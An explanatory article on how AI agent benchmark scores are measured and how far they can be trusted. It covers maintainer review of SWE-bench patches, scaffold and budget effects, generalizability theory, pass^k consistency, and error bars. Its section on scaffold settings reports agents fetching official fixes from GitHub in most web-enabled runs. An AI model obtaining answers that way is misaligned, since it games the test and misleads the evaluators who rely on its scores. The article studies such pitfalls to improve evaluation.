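In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three SWE-bench projects judged whether to accept 296 patches by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5. They didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each patch. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged, and accepted only 68%. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would have an adjusted score of 50%.

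Even after this adjustment, METR concluded that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. On average, the models scored 24 points lower under maintainers' review than under automatic grading, and 35 points lower without the adjustment. Maintainers rejected some patches over style or the project's conventions, and others because they did not solve the problem or broke other code.

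METR cautions that this result does not show that agents are unable to write acceptable code. The agents had one attempt, whereas a human developer would normally revise the work after comments, and better instructions might fix many of the complaints about quality. The maintainers also worked without their usual automatic checks, and newer models may do better. Even so, the result shows that "solved 60% of issues" should not be read as "produced acceptable repairs for 60% of issues".

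For 27 issues, METR also had maintainers review patches that the tests had rejected, and found a wrong rejection in only one. OpenAI's audit, by contrast, found faulty tests in most tasks. The results probably differ because OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model kept failing, while METR's models included weaker ones, whose failures were more often genuine.

Maintainers' decisions are an imperfect standard as well. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) surveyed reviewers and found that they were less willing to accept AI-written changes than human ones without further explanation, even when both had passed the automatic checks. METR's maintainers did not know who had written each patch, which reduces this problem. Reviewers can also accept work that fails. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) tested 30 merged changes that coding agents had written to make software faster. Eighteen delivered the improvement,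 while nine made no significant difference or made things worse.

The choice of standard can change which model comes first. On Senior SWE-Bench, a benchmark from the company Snorkel AI, GPT-5.5 leads the basic ranking with 56.8%, ahead of Claude Fable 5 with 46.5%. *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench* (Ehrenberg, 2026) reports a second score that also counts design preferences and a judge's view of the code's "taste". Claude Fable 5 leads on that score with 29.1%, ahead of GPT-5.5 with 15.9%. Either score could be described as the share of tasks a model "solved".

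OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and urged other developers to stop too, but Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, still includes the benchmark. Ganhotra (2026) argues in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that a leaderboard deserves trust only if it comes with a record of audits and checks for leaked answers.

### Why evaluators still grade automatically

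Automatic grading remains standard largely because it is cheap and fast. Pigott's results come from 3,495 runs. If an expert needed 20 minutes to review each one, the reviews would take 1,165 hours, or about 29 working weeks, and every new model would add more. OpenAI, which favours expert grading for some of its newer benchmarks, admits that this grading is "resource-intensive".

Programs also grade more consistently than people. *More Effort or a Different Model?* reports that each of its 90 patches got the same results in all three runs of the old and new tests. By contrast, METR's maintainers rejected almost a third of the patches that their projects had already merged. Outsiders can also find faults in a published test, because anyone can rerun it. Yu and colleagues could regrade thousands of old patches only because the patches and tests were public.

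Some automatic graders may already be accurate enough. WorkArena's grader checks specific records and fields in a business database, which are easier to check than free-form answers. Dong and colleagues found no wrong verdicts among the 24 runs it marked as failures, though with so few runs, the true share of wrong failure verdicts could still be as high as about 12%.

A consistent grader can still be biased. If a test misses the same fault in every run, more runs make the score more precise but not more accurate. This matters a great deal for a claim that an agent "completed 51% of tasks", but less for a comparison of two versions of a system under the same grader. METR agrees that benchmarks remain useful for comparing models.

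Evaluators can reduce the problem by checking a sample of the results. In the example at the start, where 71% of passes were sound, an expert who checked 100 randomly chosen passes would estimate that share to within about nine percentage points. Correcting the score would also require a similar sample of the fails, to estimate how many were wrongly marked.

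## Whether the score belongs to the model or to its scaffold

People usually attribute an autonomy percentage to a model, but the score comes from the model and its scaffold together. On TheAgentCompany, Claude Opus 4.8 completed more than twice as many tasks with a command line as with a fixed catalogue of tools. Any claim about the model therefore depends on how much the scaffold contributed to the score.

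### Settings that change a score

An agent's tools can change what a pass means. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) at first let DeepSeek and Qwen models use the web while fixing software bugs. In 71% of those runs, the agents fetched the official fix from GitHub. Liu and Han discarded the runs and cut off network access.

Memory modules store notes or procedures from earlier tasks for the agent to reuse, but they use tokens that could go to more steps instead. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026) compared the two options on three groups of WebArena tasks. A plain agent with up to 20 steps succeeded on 48.6% of tasks and used about 106,000 tokens per task. An agent with a module called ASI and up to 15 steps succeeded on 47.4% and used about 146,000. Managing the history of the current run can affect the score more. Liu and Han cite a study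 in which better history management nearly doubled a small model's score when the model could read only 20,000 tokens at a time.

The scaffold's instructions can conflict with the benchmark's. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports an example from AssistantBench, a set of time-consuming web searches. The benchmark's prompt instructs the agent to leave the answer blank if it cannot find the information, but the scaffold's prompt instructed it to give an answer and set a separate field to "false". Some models put their reasons for not answering in the answer field, which lowered their accuracy.

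A step limit can end a run before the agent has finished. On *SceneActBench* (2026), which tests agents on 3D scenes, raising the limit from 10 to 150 steps added 12.0 to 27.7 points, depending on the system, and changed the ranking. Raising the limit stops helping once agents no longer run out of steps. On *EpiBench* (2026), a benchmark of research workflows, success rose when the limit went from 5 to 10 tool calls but hardly changed between 10 and 15.

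Token limits and retries can have similarly large effects. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026), a study led by the UK AI Security Institute, tested six models in one simple scaffold. It set token limits well above the usual ones and let the models submit answers repeatedly.

| Benchmark | Usual token limit | Extended limit | Gain from extending the limit | Gain from resubmitting |
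|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points | 6.4 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 17.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 14.2 |

Resubmitting uses tokens, so the two gains overlap, and adding them would count some of the improvement twice. The FrontierMath figures are also rough because they come from only 12 problems.

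The gains from resubmitting also depend on feedback and on how runs are scored. McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as a success if any of its submissions was correct, and in half of the runs the model learned whether each answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting added 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 without it. A programmer's own tests might give an agent similar feedback, but someone who asks an agent a factual question usually doesn't know the answer. Without feedback, the agent also has to decide which submission to hand over. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last submission in the runs without feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks.

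A larger token limit helps only models that can use it. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a model that gained almost nothing from a much higher limit on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. On a different set, McFadyen and colleagues found that all ten models they tested were still improving at the highest limit, 50 million tokens. Newer models generally scored higher at large limits, solving harder tasks and solving them more reliably. A low limit can therefore understate a newer model's ability more than an older one's.

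Evaluators who turn every setting up to its maximum will not necessarily get the best score. Kapoor and colleagues ran four models at a lower and a higher reasoning setting, and the higher setting gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons.

Spending limits affect which systems get a score. On Online Mind2Web, a benchmark of tasks on live websites, Kapoor and colleagues spent \$171 testing GPT-5 in one scaffold and \$1,577 testing Claude Sonnet 4 in another, although the two systems' accuracy differed by only two points. They left Claude Opus 4.1 out of that benchmark because they expected the test to cost about \$20,000.

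### How much a whole scaffold matters

Kapoor and colleagues built the Holistic Agent Leaderboard to compare models, scaffolds and benchmarks under common conditions. Earlier results were hard to compare because only two of the team's nine benchmarks had results for at least four of its nine models in the same scaffold. The team ran 21,730 attempts for about \$40,000.

A scaffold built for the benchmark did better than a general-purpose one in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of scientific papers, and in 11 of 12 on a small version of SWE-bench Verified. The general-purpose scaffold was cheaper in 20 of the 24 comparisons. On Online Mind2Web, Claude models did better in the Browser-Use scaffold and OpenAI models did better in SeeAct, so the better scaffold depended on the model.

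Many comparisons of scaffolds use a single run of each system, but scores vary between runs of the same system. Liu and Han therefore compared the effect of changing the scaffold with the effect of rerunning the same system. They tested seven models in three widely used coding scaffolds: Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, which provides only a command line. On the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, changing the scaffold altered the outcome of 13% of tasks in the median comparison, and so did a rerun. On a larger set of 445 tasks, they could rule out a difference of more than 5 points between scaffolds in 8 of 12 comparisons.

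There were exceptions in both directions. OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other scaffolds with one Qwen model, partly because it did not continue responses that the output limit had cut off. It scored 14 points above mini-SWE-agent with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the 45 hardest tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 solved between 36 and 38 of those 45 tasks in every run, whichever scaffold it used.

Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models in three scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. They also found fairly small differences in success, with 0 to 8 points between scaffolds running the same model. But OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose, another open-source scaffold. Two systems with nearly the same success rate can therefore cost very different amounts to run.

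*When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger differences, even though one of its benchmarks consists of the same 45 tasks that Liu and Han used. MiniMax M3 passed 30.6% of its runs in the Codex CLI scaffold and 62.8% in OpenCode. Kimi K2.7 ranged from 10.6% to 48.9% across four scaffolds. The two studies got similar results for the one system they clearly share, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in OpenCode, which passed 24% of Liu and Han's runs and 22% of those by Zhang and colleagues. The studies probably disagree about the size of the scaffold's effect mainly because they tested different models and scaffolds, and some combinations work badly together.

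The way evaluators connect a scaffold to a benchmark can also change the score a lot. Liu and Han cite a comparison in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection and 73.4% with a complete one. The 19.1% would be a poor measure of either the model or the scaffold as people normally use it.

### Generalizability theory

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) measures how much rankings depend on the scaffold. Its method comes from generalizability theory, which researchers developed for tests of people.

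Suppose several examiners mark several essays by each student. A strict examiner lowers everyone's marks equally, so the ranking stays the same. An examiner who likes one student's style can change the ranking, and so can a question that suits one student. Generalizability theory divides the variance of the marks (how spread out they are) among sources like these, then estimates how much of the difference between students would remain with other examiners and questions.

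Hardy and colleagues replace the students with models, the questions with tasks and the examiners with scaffolds. For models that all attempt the same tasks in the same scaffolds, their formula is

reliability of model rankings = M ÷ (M + TM ÷ t + MS ÷ s + R ÷ (t × s))

where t is the number of tasks, s is the number of scaffolds, and the other letters are variances:

- M is the variance between models that persists across tasks and scaffolds.
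- TM is the task-model variance, which arises because some tasks suit some models.
- MS is the model-scaffold variance, which arises because some models suit some scaffolds.
- R is the residual, which covers everything else, including chance.

Adding tasks reduces the effect of TM and R, but only adding scaffolds reduces the effect of MS. The formula leaves out the general quality of a scaffold, because a scaffold that helps every model equally does not change their order. The result lies between 0 and 1 and equals the squared correlation between the models' measured scores and the scores they would average over all similar tasks and scaffolds.

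Suppose M is 1, MS is 0.5, TM is 1 and R is 3.29. R is π² ÷ 3, the standard residual variance for a statistical model of passes and fails that works in log-odds, as theirs does.

| Tasks | Scaffolds | Calculation | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 1 ÷ (1 + 0.02 + 0.5 + 0.066) | 0.63 |
| 150 | 1 | 1 ÷ (1 + 0.007 + 0.5 + 0.022) | 0.65 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 1 ÷ (1 + 0.5) | 0.67 |
| 50 | 3 | 1 ÷ (1 + 0.02 + 0.167 + 0.022) | 0.83 |

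Running 150 tasks in one scaffold takes as many runs per model as running 50 tasks in each of three scaffolds. Adding the tasks raises reliability by 0.02, while adding the scaffolds raises it by 0.20.

The calculation changes if the aim is to rank complete systems. A good match between a model and its scaffold is then part of what the evaluator wants to measure, so MS counts as a real difference instead of an error. So does the variance between scaffolds. If that variance is 0.5 and the task-scaffold variance is 1, the reliability with 50 tasks is

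(1 + 0.5 + 0.5) ÷ (1 + 0.5 + 0.5 + (1 + 1 + 3.29) ÷ 50) = 0.95

The same 50 tasks can thus rank systems very reliably and models only moderately well.

Hardy and colleagues also define inter-scaffold reliability, which measures how far two scaffolds rank the same models in the same order on the same tasks:

inter-scaffold reliability = (M + TM ÷ t) ÷ (M + TM ÷ t + MS + R ÷ t)

With 50 tasks and the variances above, the ratio is 1.02 ÷ 1.586, or 0.64. TM counts as a real difference here because both scaffolds are run on the same tasks.

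### How reliable current rankings are

Hardy and colleagues analysed 30,859 runs on 22 benchmarks. Nearly all of the runs, 29,923, came from the nine benchmarks of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, and the rest came from a collection of difficult tasks called the Harbor Index. The main results concern the nine:

| What the analysis measures | Lowest benchmark | Highest benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability of rankings of systems | 0.94 | 0.99 |
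| Reliability of rankings of models | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| Inter-scaffold reliability | 0.15 | 0.85 |

Inter-scaffold reliability was highest on CORE-Bench Hard and lowest on Online Mind2Web, where Claude models had done better in one scaffold and OpenAI models in another. Even unlimited tasks of the same kind would raise the reliability of model rankings on Online Mind2Web only from 0.148 to 0.153, and by no more than about 0.10 on any benchmark. When the aim is to rank models across many kinds of work, it helps more to spread the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one, which would raise the projected reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75.

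These figures concern rankings, but an autonomy percentage is a score, and Hardy and colleagues found that scores were substantially less reliable than rankings on every benchmark. Scaffolds also seem to affect which tasks get done. The analysis gives an 84% probability that success on particular tasks varies more between scaffolds than between models. If so, two systems could both score 50% while completing rather different sets of tasks.

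The data are too sparse for precise estimates. Each benchmark has only two or three scaffolds, and 11 of the 13 scaffolds appear on only one benchmark each. On USACO, a set of programming contest problems, only one of the 13 models ran in both scaffolds. The 95% interval for inter-scaffold reliability is 0.004 to 0.577 on Online Mind2Web and 0.631 to 0.947 on CORE-Bench Hard. The two benchmarks fairly clearly differ, but the size of the difference is much less certain.

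The choice of scaffolds matters too. Most benchmarks pair a general-purpose scaffold with one built for that benchmark, and two general-purpose scaffolds might agree more often. The list for the τ-bench airline tasks also includes a scaffold that Kapoor and colleagues had dropped from their analysis because its built-in examples came from the benchmark. Reliability also depends on which models are compared. If they are all about equally good, M is small and reliability is low even if the test is well designed.

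### Assigning failures to the model or the scaffold

A failed run does not show which part of the system caused the failure. In *When Agents Fail*, Zhang and colleagues tested four models with each of four general-purpose scaffolds on four benchmarks, used three of the models on two more benchmarks, and ran every task four times. Despite the paper's subtitle, "Model or Harness—Who's to Blame?", they do not assign each failure to one or the other.

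For each run, they recorded whether the agent did the task and, separately, whether the run was a valid completion, meaning that it ended normally and left something for the grader to mark. Combining the two shows where to look for the cause:

| What happened | Where to look |
|---|---|
| The run ended abnormally | Time limits, the model's use of the scaffold's tools, recovery from errors |
| The run ended normally but left nothing valid to grade | How the system decides to stop and submits its work |
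| The run was a valid completion but the task was not done | Planning, turning plans into actions, support for the particular task |

To find combinations that work unusually well or badly, they calculated

pairing effect = the pair's valid completion rate − the model's average − the scaffold's average + the overall average

Suppose a model averages 80% across scaffolds, a scaffold averages 70% across models, and the overall average is 75%. The expected rate when using that model with that scaffold is 80 + 70 − 75 = 75%, so an actual rate of 83% gives a pairing effect of +8 points. Kimi K2.7 had a pairing effect of +8.7 points in the Pi CLI scaffold and −5.1 points in DeepAgents.

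Kimi's low score in Codex CLI on ClawMark, a benchmark of office work that lasts several simulated days, came from the combination of the two rather than from either alone. Kimi averaged only 12 out of 100 in Codex CLI, although every run was a valid completion. In OpenCode, it averaged 70, with 88% of runs valid completions, so the model could evidently do much of the work. Codex CLI was not generally unsuitable either, since MiniMax M3 scored 58 in it and Qwen3.6 scored 61.

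Zhang and colleagues checked whether the 58-point gap came from runs where the model's reasoning included a planned action but its response contained no action or text. This happened in 6.75% of runs in Codex CLI, 40.5% in Pi CLI, and none in the other two scaffolds. Kimi also averaged 12 in Pi CLI, but within each affected scaffold, the runs with missing actions scored less than 1.3 points below the others. Missing actions therefore explain very little of the gap, and its main cause remains unknown.

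Vats and Golev found that the way a run fails can depend on the scaffold. With both models, Goose usually stopped when it got stuck. OpenHands more often submitted a wrong solution or ran out of turns, and OpenCode ran out of time. Part of this pattern comes from the test settings, because OpenCode had no turn limit to reach. The differences still matter to a user, who can see that an agent has stopped but may not notice that its work is wrong.

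Some failures come from the agent's environment. In three of the benchmarks on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, agents met at least one obstacle, such as a crashed browser or a missing file, in roughly 40% of failed tasks. Kapoor and colleagues did not show that these obstacles caused the failures, so 40% is not an estimate of how many failures the environment caused. Classifications of failures can also hide the scaffold's role. When Dong and colleagues sorted the genuine failures in their audit of computer-use agents, they used one category for both incorrect tool use by the model and scaffolds that did not offer the necessary action.

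### The best available system or a fixed scaffold

When testing models, some evaluators build the best scaffold they can for each one, while others put every model in the same scaffold. Zhang and colleagues' results on the 45 SWE-bench tasks show how much the score depends on this choice.

| Method of comparison | DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview | MiniMax M3 |
|---|---|---|
| Each model in its best scaffold | 36.1% | 62.8% |
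| Both models in Codex CLI | 36.1% | 30.6% |
| Both models in OpenCode | 32.2% | 62.8% |
| Average over four scaffolds | 33.8% | 44.2% |

The argument for using the best available system is that a low score may reflect a poor set-up. McFadyen and colleagues compare a tight token limit to testing a human expert under severe time pressure. The argument is particularly strong for dangerous abilities such as hacking, because a determined user will not stop at the evaluator's default settings. A score from the best available system supports the claim that the model can do at least this much with a suitable scaffold and budget, but it does not show that an ordinary user will get the same result.

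A model's best score across scaffolds is a weak basis for comparing models, because evaluators may have worked harder on one system than on another. Choosing the best of several scores also biases the result upward, since the highest score probably benefited from chance. Adjusting the scaffold on tasks separate from the scored ones, as METR does, reduces this bias.

Using a fixed scaffold removes one explanation for a difference between models. Vats and Golev consider comparisons between models valid when the scaffold is the same. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), which classifies coding scaffolds along 12 dimensions, similarly argues that if two agents differ in both model and scaffold, nobody can tell which one caused a difference in their behaviour. A fixed scaffold supports the claim that one model does better than another in that scaffold. The claim has to include the scaffold's name, because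 the order of the two models in the table above reverses when the fixed scaffold changes from Codex CLI to OpenCode.

The budget has to match as well. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing models at equal budgets over a wide range and publishing the whole curve of score against budget, because a single low limit can hide the progress of newer models. To support a general claim about a model, Hardy and colleagues recommend testing the model in several scaffolds and reporting how much the conclusions change. This is the most expensive option, and even an average over four scaffolds represents only similar scaffolds.

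A company that wants to know how much of its work a particular product can do unaided needs only a test of that product, with the settings and spending limit its staff will use. It doesn't need to know which scaffold works best for some other model.

However, the product may change after the test. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replace the model behind an unchanged name without notice, and Liu and Han report that developers of popular scaffolds release more than two versions a day. Many of those releases may make little difference to the success rate. In one study that Liu and Han cite, 35 consecutive releases of a scaffold brought no significant gain in score with the same model but nearly doubled token use.

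## One success, repeated success and chance

Language models normally choose their words partly at random, so two runs of the same task can take different steps and get different results, even with the same instruction, scaffold and settings. Many evaluators run an agent only once per task, so they cannot tell from a success whether the agent would always solve the task or was lucky.

### Average success, pass@k and pass^k

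Evaluators who run each task several times can report three figures:

- The average success rate, which papers often call pass@1, is the chance that a single run at a task succeeds, averaged over all the tasks.
- pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs at a task succeeds, averaged in the same way.
- pass^k, pronounced "pass hat k", is the chance that all k runs at a task succeed.

Researchers first used pass@k for code generation, where they can run tests to find a working answer. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) proposed pass^k for work such as customer service, where an agent has to handle the same request correctly every time. On the benchmark's retail tasks, GPT-4o's average success rate was about 61%, but its pass^8 was below 25%.

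Suppose agent A has a 70% chance of passing each task, while agent B always passes the same 70% of tasks and never passes the rest. Over four independent runs, A's pass@4 is 1 − 0.3⁴, or about 99%, and its pass^4 is 0.7⁴, or about 24%. B scores 70% on both.

| | Average success | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 70% | 99% | 24% |
| Agent B | 70% | 70% | 70% |

The agents have the same headline score but are not equally useful without supervision. A company with the same tasks every month can find out which ones B passes, leave those to B and give the rest to its staff. The company can't safely leave any task to A, which fails each one three times in ten. On a new task that the company needs done only once, both agents have the same 70% chance of success if the task resembles the ones in the test.

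To estimate these figures from n runs per task, of which c passed, Yao and colleagues consider every possible choice of k runs:

pass^k = the average over tasks of C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

pass@k = the average over tasks of 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. If an agent passes five of six runs, there are 15 ways to choose four of them, and five of those contain only passes. The task's pass^4 score is therefore 5/15, or 33%, which is then averaged with the scores for the other tasks. Raising the pass rate of 5/6 to the fourth power would give 48%, and this shortcut tends to overstate consistency when there are few runs.

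### Repeated runs of current agents

Real agents fall somewhere between A and B. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, ran each agent 20 times on 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim. Claude Opus 5 had the highest average success rate, 66.5%, and passed 47.5% of the tasks in all 20 runs. An agent like A with the same average would have a pass^20 of only 0.03%, so Claude Opus 5 is much closer to B. Qwen3.8-27B, a small open model, averaged 51.7%. It passed 89.4% of the tasks at least once but only 10.9% in all 20 runs. The simulated customers' wording varied between runs, so these figures cover a range of conversations about each task.

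*FinancialAuditBench* (2026) includes two models with the same average and different consistency:

| Model | Average success | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69% | 87% | 44% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 66% | 82% | 31% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44% | 64% | 18% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 44% | 76% | 13% |

GPT-6 Astra solved more tasks at least once than GPT-5.6 Sol did, but there were fewer tasks that it solved on every attempt. GLM-5.2 averaged only 29% but had a pass^8 of 16%, higher than GPT-6 Astra's.

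The gap can be much smaller. On the 467 tasks in *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), which require long chains of calls to other software, the strongest models' pass^5 was only 1.8 to 3.8 points below their average success rate, compared with 26.3 points for GPT-5.4 mini. Across all the models, pass@5 ranged only from 85.4% to 92.3%, while pass^5 ranged from 42.2% to 86.1%. The strongest models passed most of these tasks, which probably explains their consistency, since harder tasks leave more room for results to vary.

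Average success is still a fair guide to which agent is more consistent. In *OpenGameEval* (2026), a benchmark of programming in a game engine, success rates were about 31 points lower when agents had to pass all five runs than when they had to pass at least one. But the rankings of agents by all-five success and by average success had a correlation of 0.90.

Small early differences can lead to very different results. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified and found that two runs of the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their text, then pursued different solutions. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), where agents use business software, one model scored 0.80 on an expense task in one run and 0.10 in another. Scores varied most on tasks that involved several applications, which give an agent more chances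 to make a mistake.

Evaluators can reduce the randomness in a model's choice of words by setting its "temperature" to zero, but this does not make runs identical, because the hardware and software also introduce small differences. A temperature of zero can also make the agent worse. One system that Bjarnason and colleagues tested solved 31.4% of tasks at its usual temperature and 20.4% at zero.

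### Whether reliability has risen with average success

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran each task five times on GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for a general assistant, and on the 26 τ-bench airline tasks without known errors. Their 12 measures fall into four groups:

| Group | What the measures cover |
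|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, take similar steps and use similar resources |
| Robustness | Whether success survives tool failures, changed data formats and reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results and separates passes from failures |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how much harm this could do |

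The measure closest to the question of whether success would recur is outcome consistency:

outcome consistency = the average over tasks of (2p − 1)²

Here p is the fraction of runs that pass on a given task. Agent A would score 0.16 and agent B would score 1. An agent that failed every run would also score 1, so the measure means little unless the success rate is reported with it.

Average success rose steadily over the two years, but Rabanser and colleagues found only small improvements in overall reliability, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. Outcome consistency remained low for all models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The clearest progress was in calibration, meaning that newer models' stated confidence was closer to their actual success rates.

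The number of tasks agents can do dependably may have grown despite these results. If the share of tasks an agent always passes rises from 30% to 70%, and it always fails the rest, its outcome consistency stays at 1 while its pass^k more than doubles. The overall score also penalizes an agent for reaching the right result by a different route each time, which many users would not mind. Rabanser and colleagues used only one scaffold per benchmark, and the newest models they tested, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, are no longer the strongest.

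They also argue that reliability should be measured separately from capability, because two agents with the same success rate can fail in different ways. They accept the objection that a sufficiently capable agent would be reliable, but only for an agent that never fails, and current agents are far from that point.

Results on very easy questions give the objection some support. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) gave models elementary questions with no tools or scaffold. GPT-6.2 Astra answered 97.8% correctly on average and had a pass^4 of 97.5%. When success required four correct answers to each of four versions of a question, its score fell to 92.4%. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind on average success and 29.4 points behind on this stricter measure. Much of the increase in the gap is arithmetic, because a model that has to be right 16 times has more chances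 to fail.

An agent like B is most useful when people know in advance which tasks it will pass. They can learn this from past runs for recurring tasks, but for a new task they would have to rely on the agent's own confidence. On GAIA, Rabanser and colleagues found no noticeable improvement in how well confidence separated passes from failures, and some of the most recent models were worse at it.

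### How chance affects a score

A success rate also depends on which tasks happen to be in the benchmark. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats them as a random sample from a much larger set of similar tasks. With one run per task, the uncertainty is

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

95% interval = p ± 1.96 × standard error

where p is the success rate and n is the number of tasks. An agent that passes half of 50 independent tasks has a standard error of 7.1 points, so the interval is 50% plus or minus 14 points, or 36% to 64%. With 200 tasks, the margin falls to 7 points, and with 1,000 it falls to 3.

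Repeating each task K times reduces only part of the uncertainty:

variance of the score = (variance between tasks + average variance between runs ÷ K) ÷ n

On 50 tasks with one run each, agents A and B both have a margin of error of about 13 points. Running each task four times cuts A's margin to about 6 points, because all of A's variation is between runs of the same task. B's margin stays at 13 points, because B gets the same result each time it repeats a task. B's remaining uncertainty is about whether the 50 tasks were typical, and only adding more tasks can reduce it.

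By the formula above, one run at each of Li and colleagues' 507 tasks would have given Claude Opus 5's average a standard error of about 2.1 points. Twenty runs at each task reduced it only to 1.9. Treating all 10,140 runs as independent would have given about 0.5, which is far too small. Repeated runs are essential for measuring pass^k, but they do little to make this agent's average more precise.

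Chance differences between runs can still be large enough to mislead. Bjarnason and colleagues ran each system ten times on the same 500 tasks, and the gap between a system's highest and lowest scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points across systems. A reported gain of two or three points from a single run may therefore be due to chance.

Related tasks widen the interval because their results are not independent. Suppose 50 tasks form ten groups of five, and an agent always passes or fails a whole group together. The evaluator then has only ten independent results, and at a 50% success rate, the margin of error is 31 percentage points instead of 14. Miller found that on a reading test with many questions about each passage, accounting for the grouping tripled the standard error. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Messing found that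 typical evaluations report standard errors that are 40 to 60% too small, so the correct intervals would be about 1.7 to 2.5 times as wide.

Comparing two agents on the same tasks makes it easier to detect a difference, because tasks that are hard for one tend to be hard for the other. Suppose one agent passes 60 of 100 tasks and another passes 50. If they attempted different tasks, the margin of error on the 10-point difference would be about 14 points, so chance could explain it. Now suppose they attempted the same tasks, and both passed the same 48, only the first passed another 12, only the second passed another 2, and neither passed the remaining 38. The margin of error is then about 7 points, and chance is an unlikely explanation.

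Leaderboards need a further correction because they compare many agents. Ten agents make 45 pairs, and if all ten were equally good, about two pairs would still appear to differ at the usual 5% threshold. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) recommends accounting for both the shared tasks and the number of comparisons.

These intervals do not account for faulty grading or an unrepresentative choice of tasks. They also apply to one system, and Hardy and colleagues showed that adding tasks does not remove the uncertainty from the choice of scaffold.

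### Work that needs success rates above 98%

Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system. A person who reviews an assistant's work can catch the failures. Without that review, the success rate an agent needs depends on what a failure costs. If the agent saves s on every task and an unnoticed failure costs L, using it pays only if

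success rate > 1 − s ÷ L

If an agent saves \$20 per task and a failure costs \$1,000, it has to succeed more than 98% of the time to save money overall, the level METR gives for some kinds of work. Long processes require higher reliability at each step. If 20 steps must all succeed and failures are independent, a 98% success rate per step gives only a 67% chance of completing the process. Completing it 98% of the time requires a 99.9% success rate per step.

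Rates this high are hard to demonstrate. An agent with a true success rate of 99% has about a 5% chance of passing 300 independent tasks in a row, so it takes roughly 300 passes in a row to show with 95% confidence that a rate is above 99%. A perfect score on 50 tasks shows, with the same confidence, only that the rate is above about 94%. METR adds that the tasks have to be diverse and realistic, or the test may leave out the kind of task the agent would fail. Rabanser and colleagues cite a safety standard that requires the probability of a dangerous failure to be below 1 in 100,000. By the same calculation, demonstrating that would take about 300,000 tasks without a failure, compared with the 165 tasks in τ-bench.

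Labelling errors also limit what a benchmark can show. If 2% of its tasks are defective, no honest result can demonstrate a 99% success rate. METR points out that every model's estimated 99% time horizon would then be zero. Labelling errors can also inflate scores. A grader that misses half of all failures would turn a true success rate of 98% into a score of 99%.

Few benchmarks are accurate enough for this purpose without extensive checking. Even with elementary questions, Kelly and colleagues discarded 115 of 251 groups during their quality audit, for reasons such as ambiguous wording and wrong reference answers.

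### When one success in several attempts is enough

pass^k undervalues an agent whose work is cheap to check. If a programmer has reliable tests, an agent can keep trying and hand over the first solution that passes. Agent A would then deliver correct work on 99% of tasks within four attempts, and it would need only about 1.4 attempts per task on average. Agent B would still deliver 70%, so A becomes the better choice. Bjarnason and colleagues describe this as the good side of randomness. One of their systems solved 34.4% of tasks on average but solved 52.9% at least once in five runs.

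The benefit depends on how good the check is. Suppose a test accepts all of A's correct solutions but also a quarter of its wrong ones. Within four attempts, A would deliver correct work on about 90% of tasks and wrong work on nearly all the others. On harder tasks, where each attempt has a 20% chance of success, half of the accepted solutions would be wrong.

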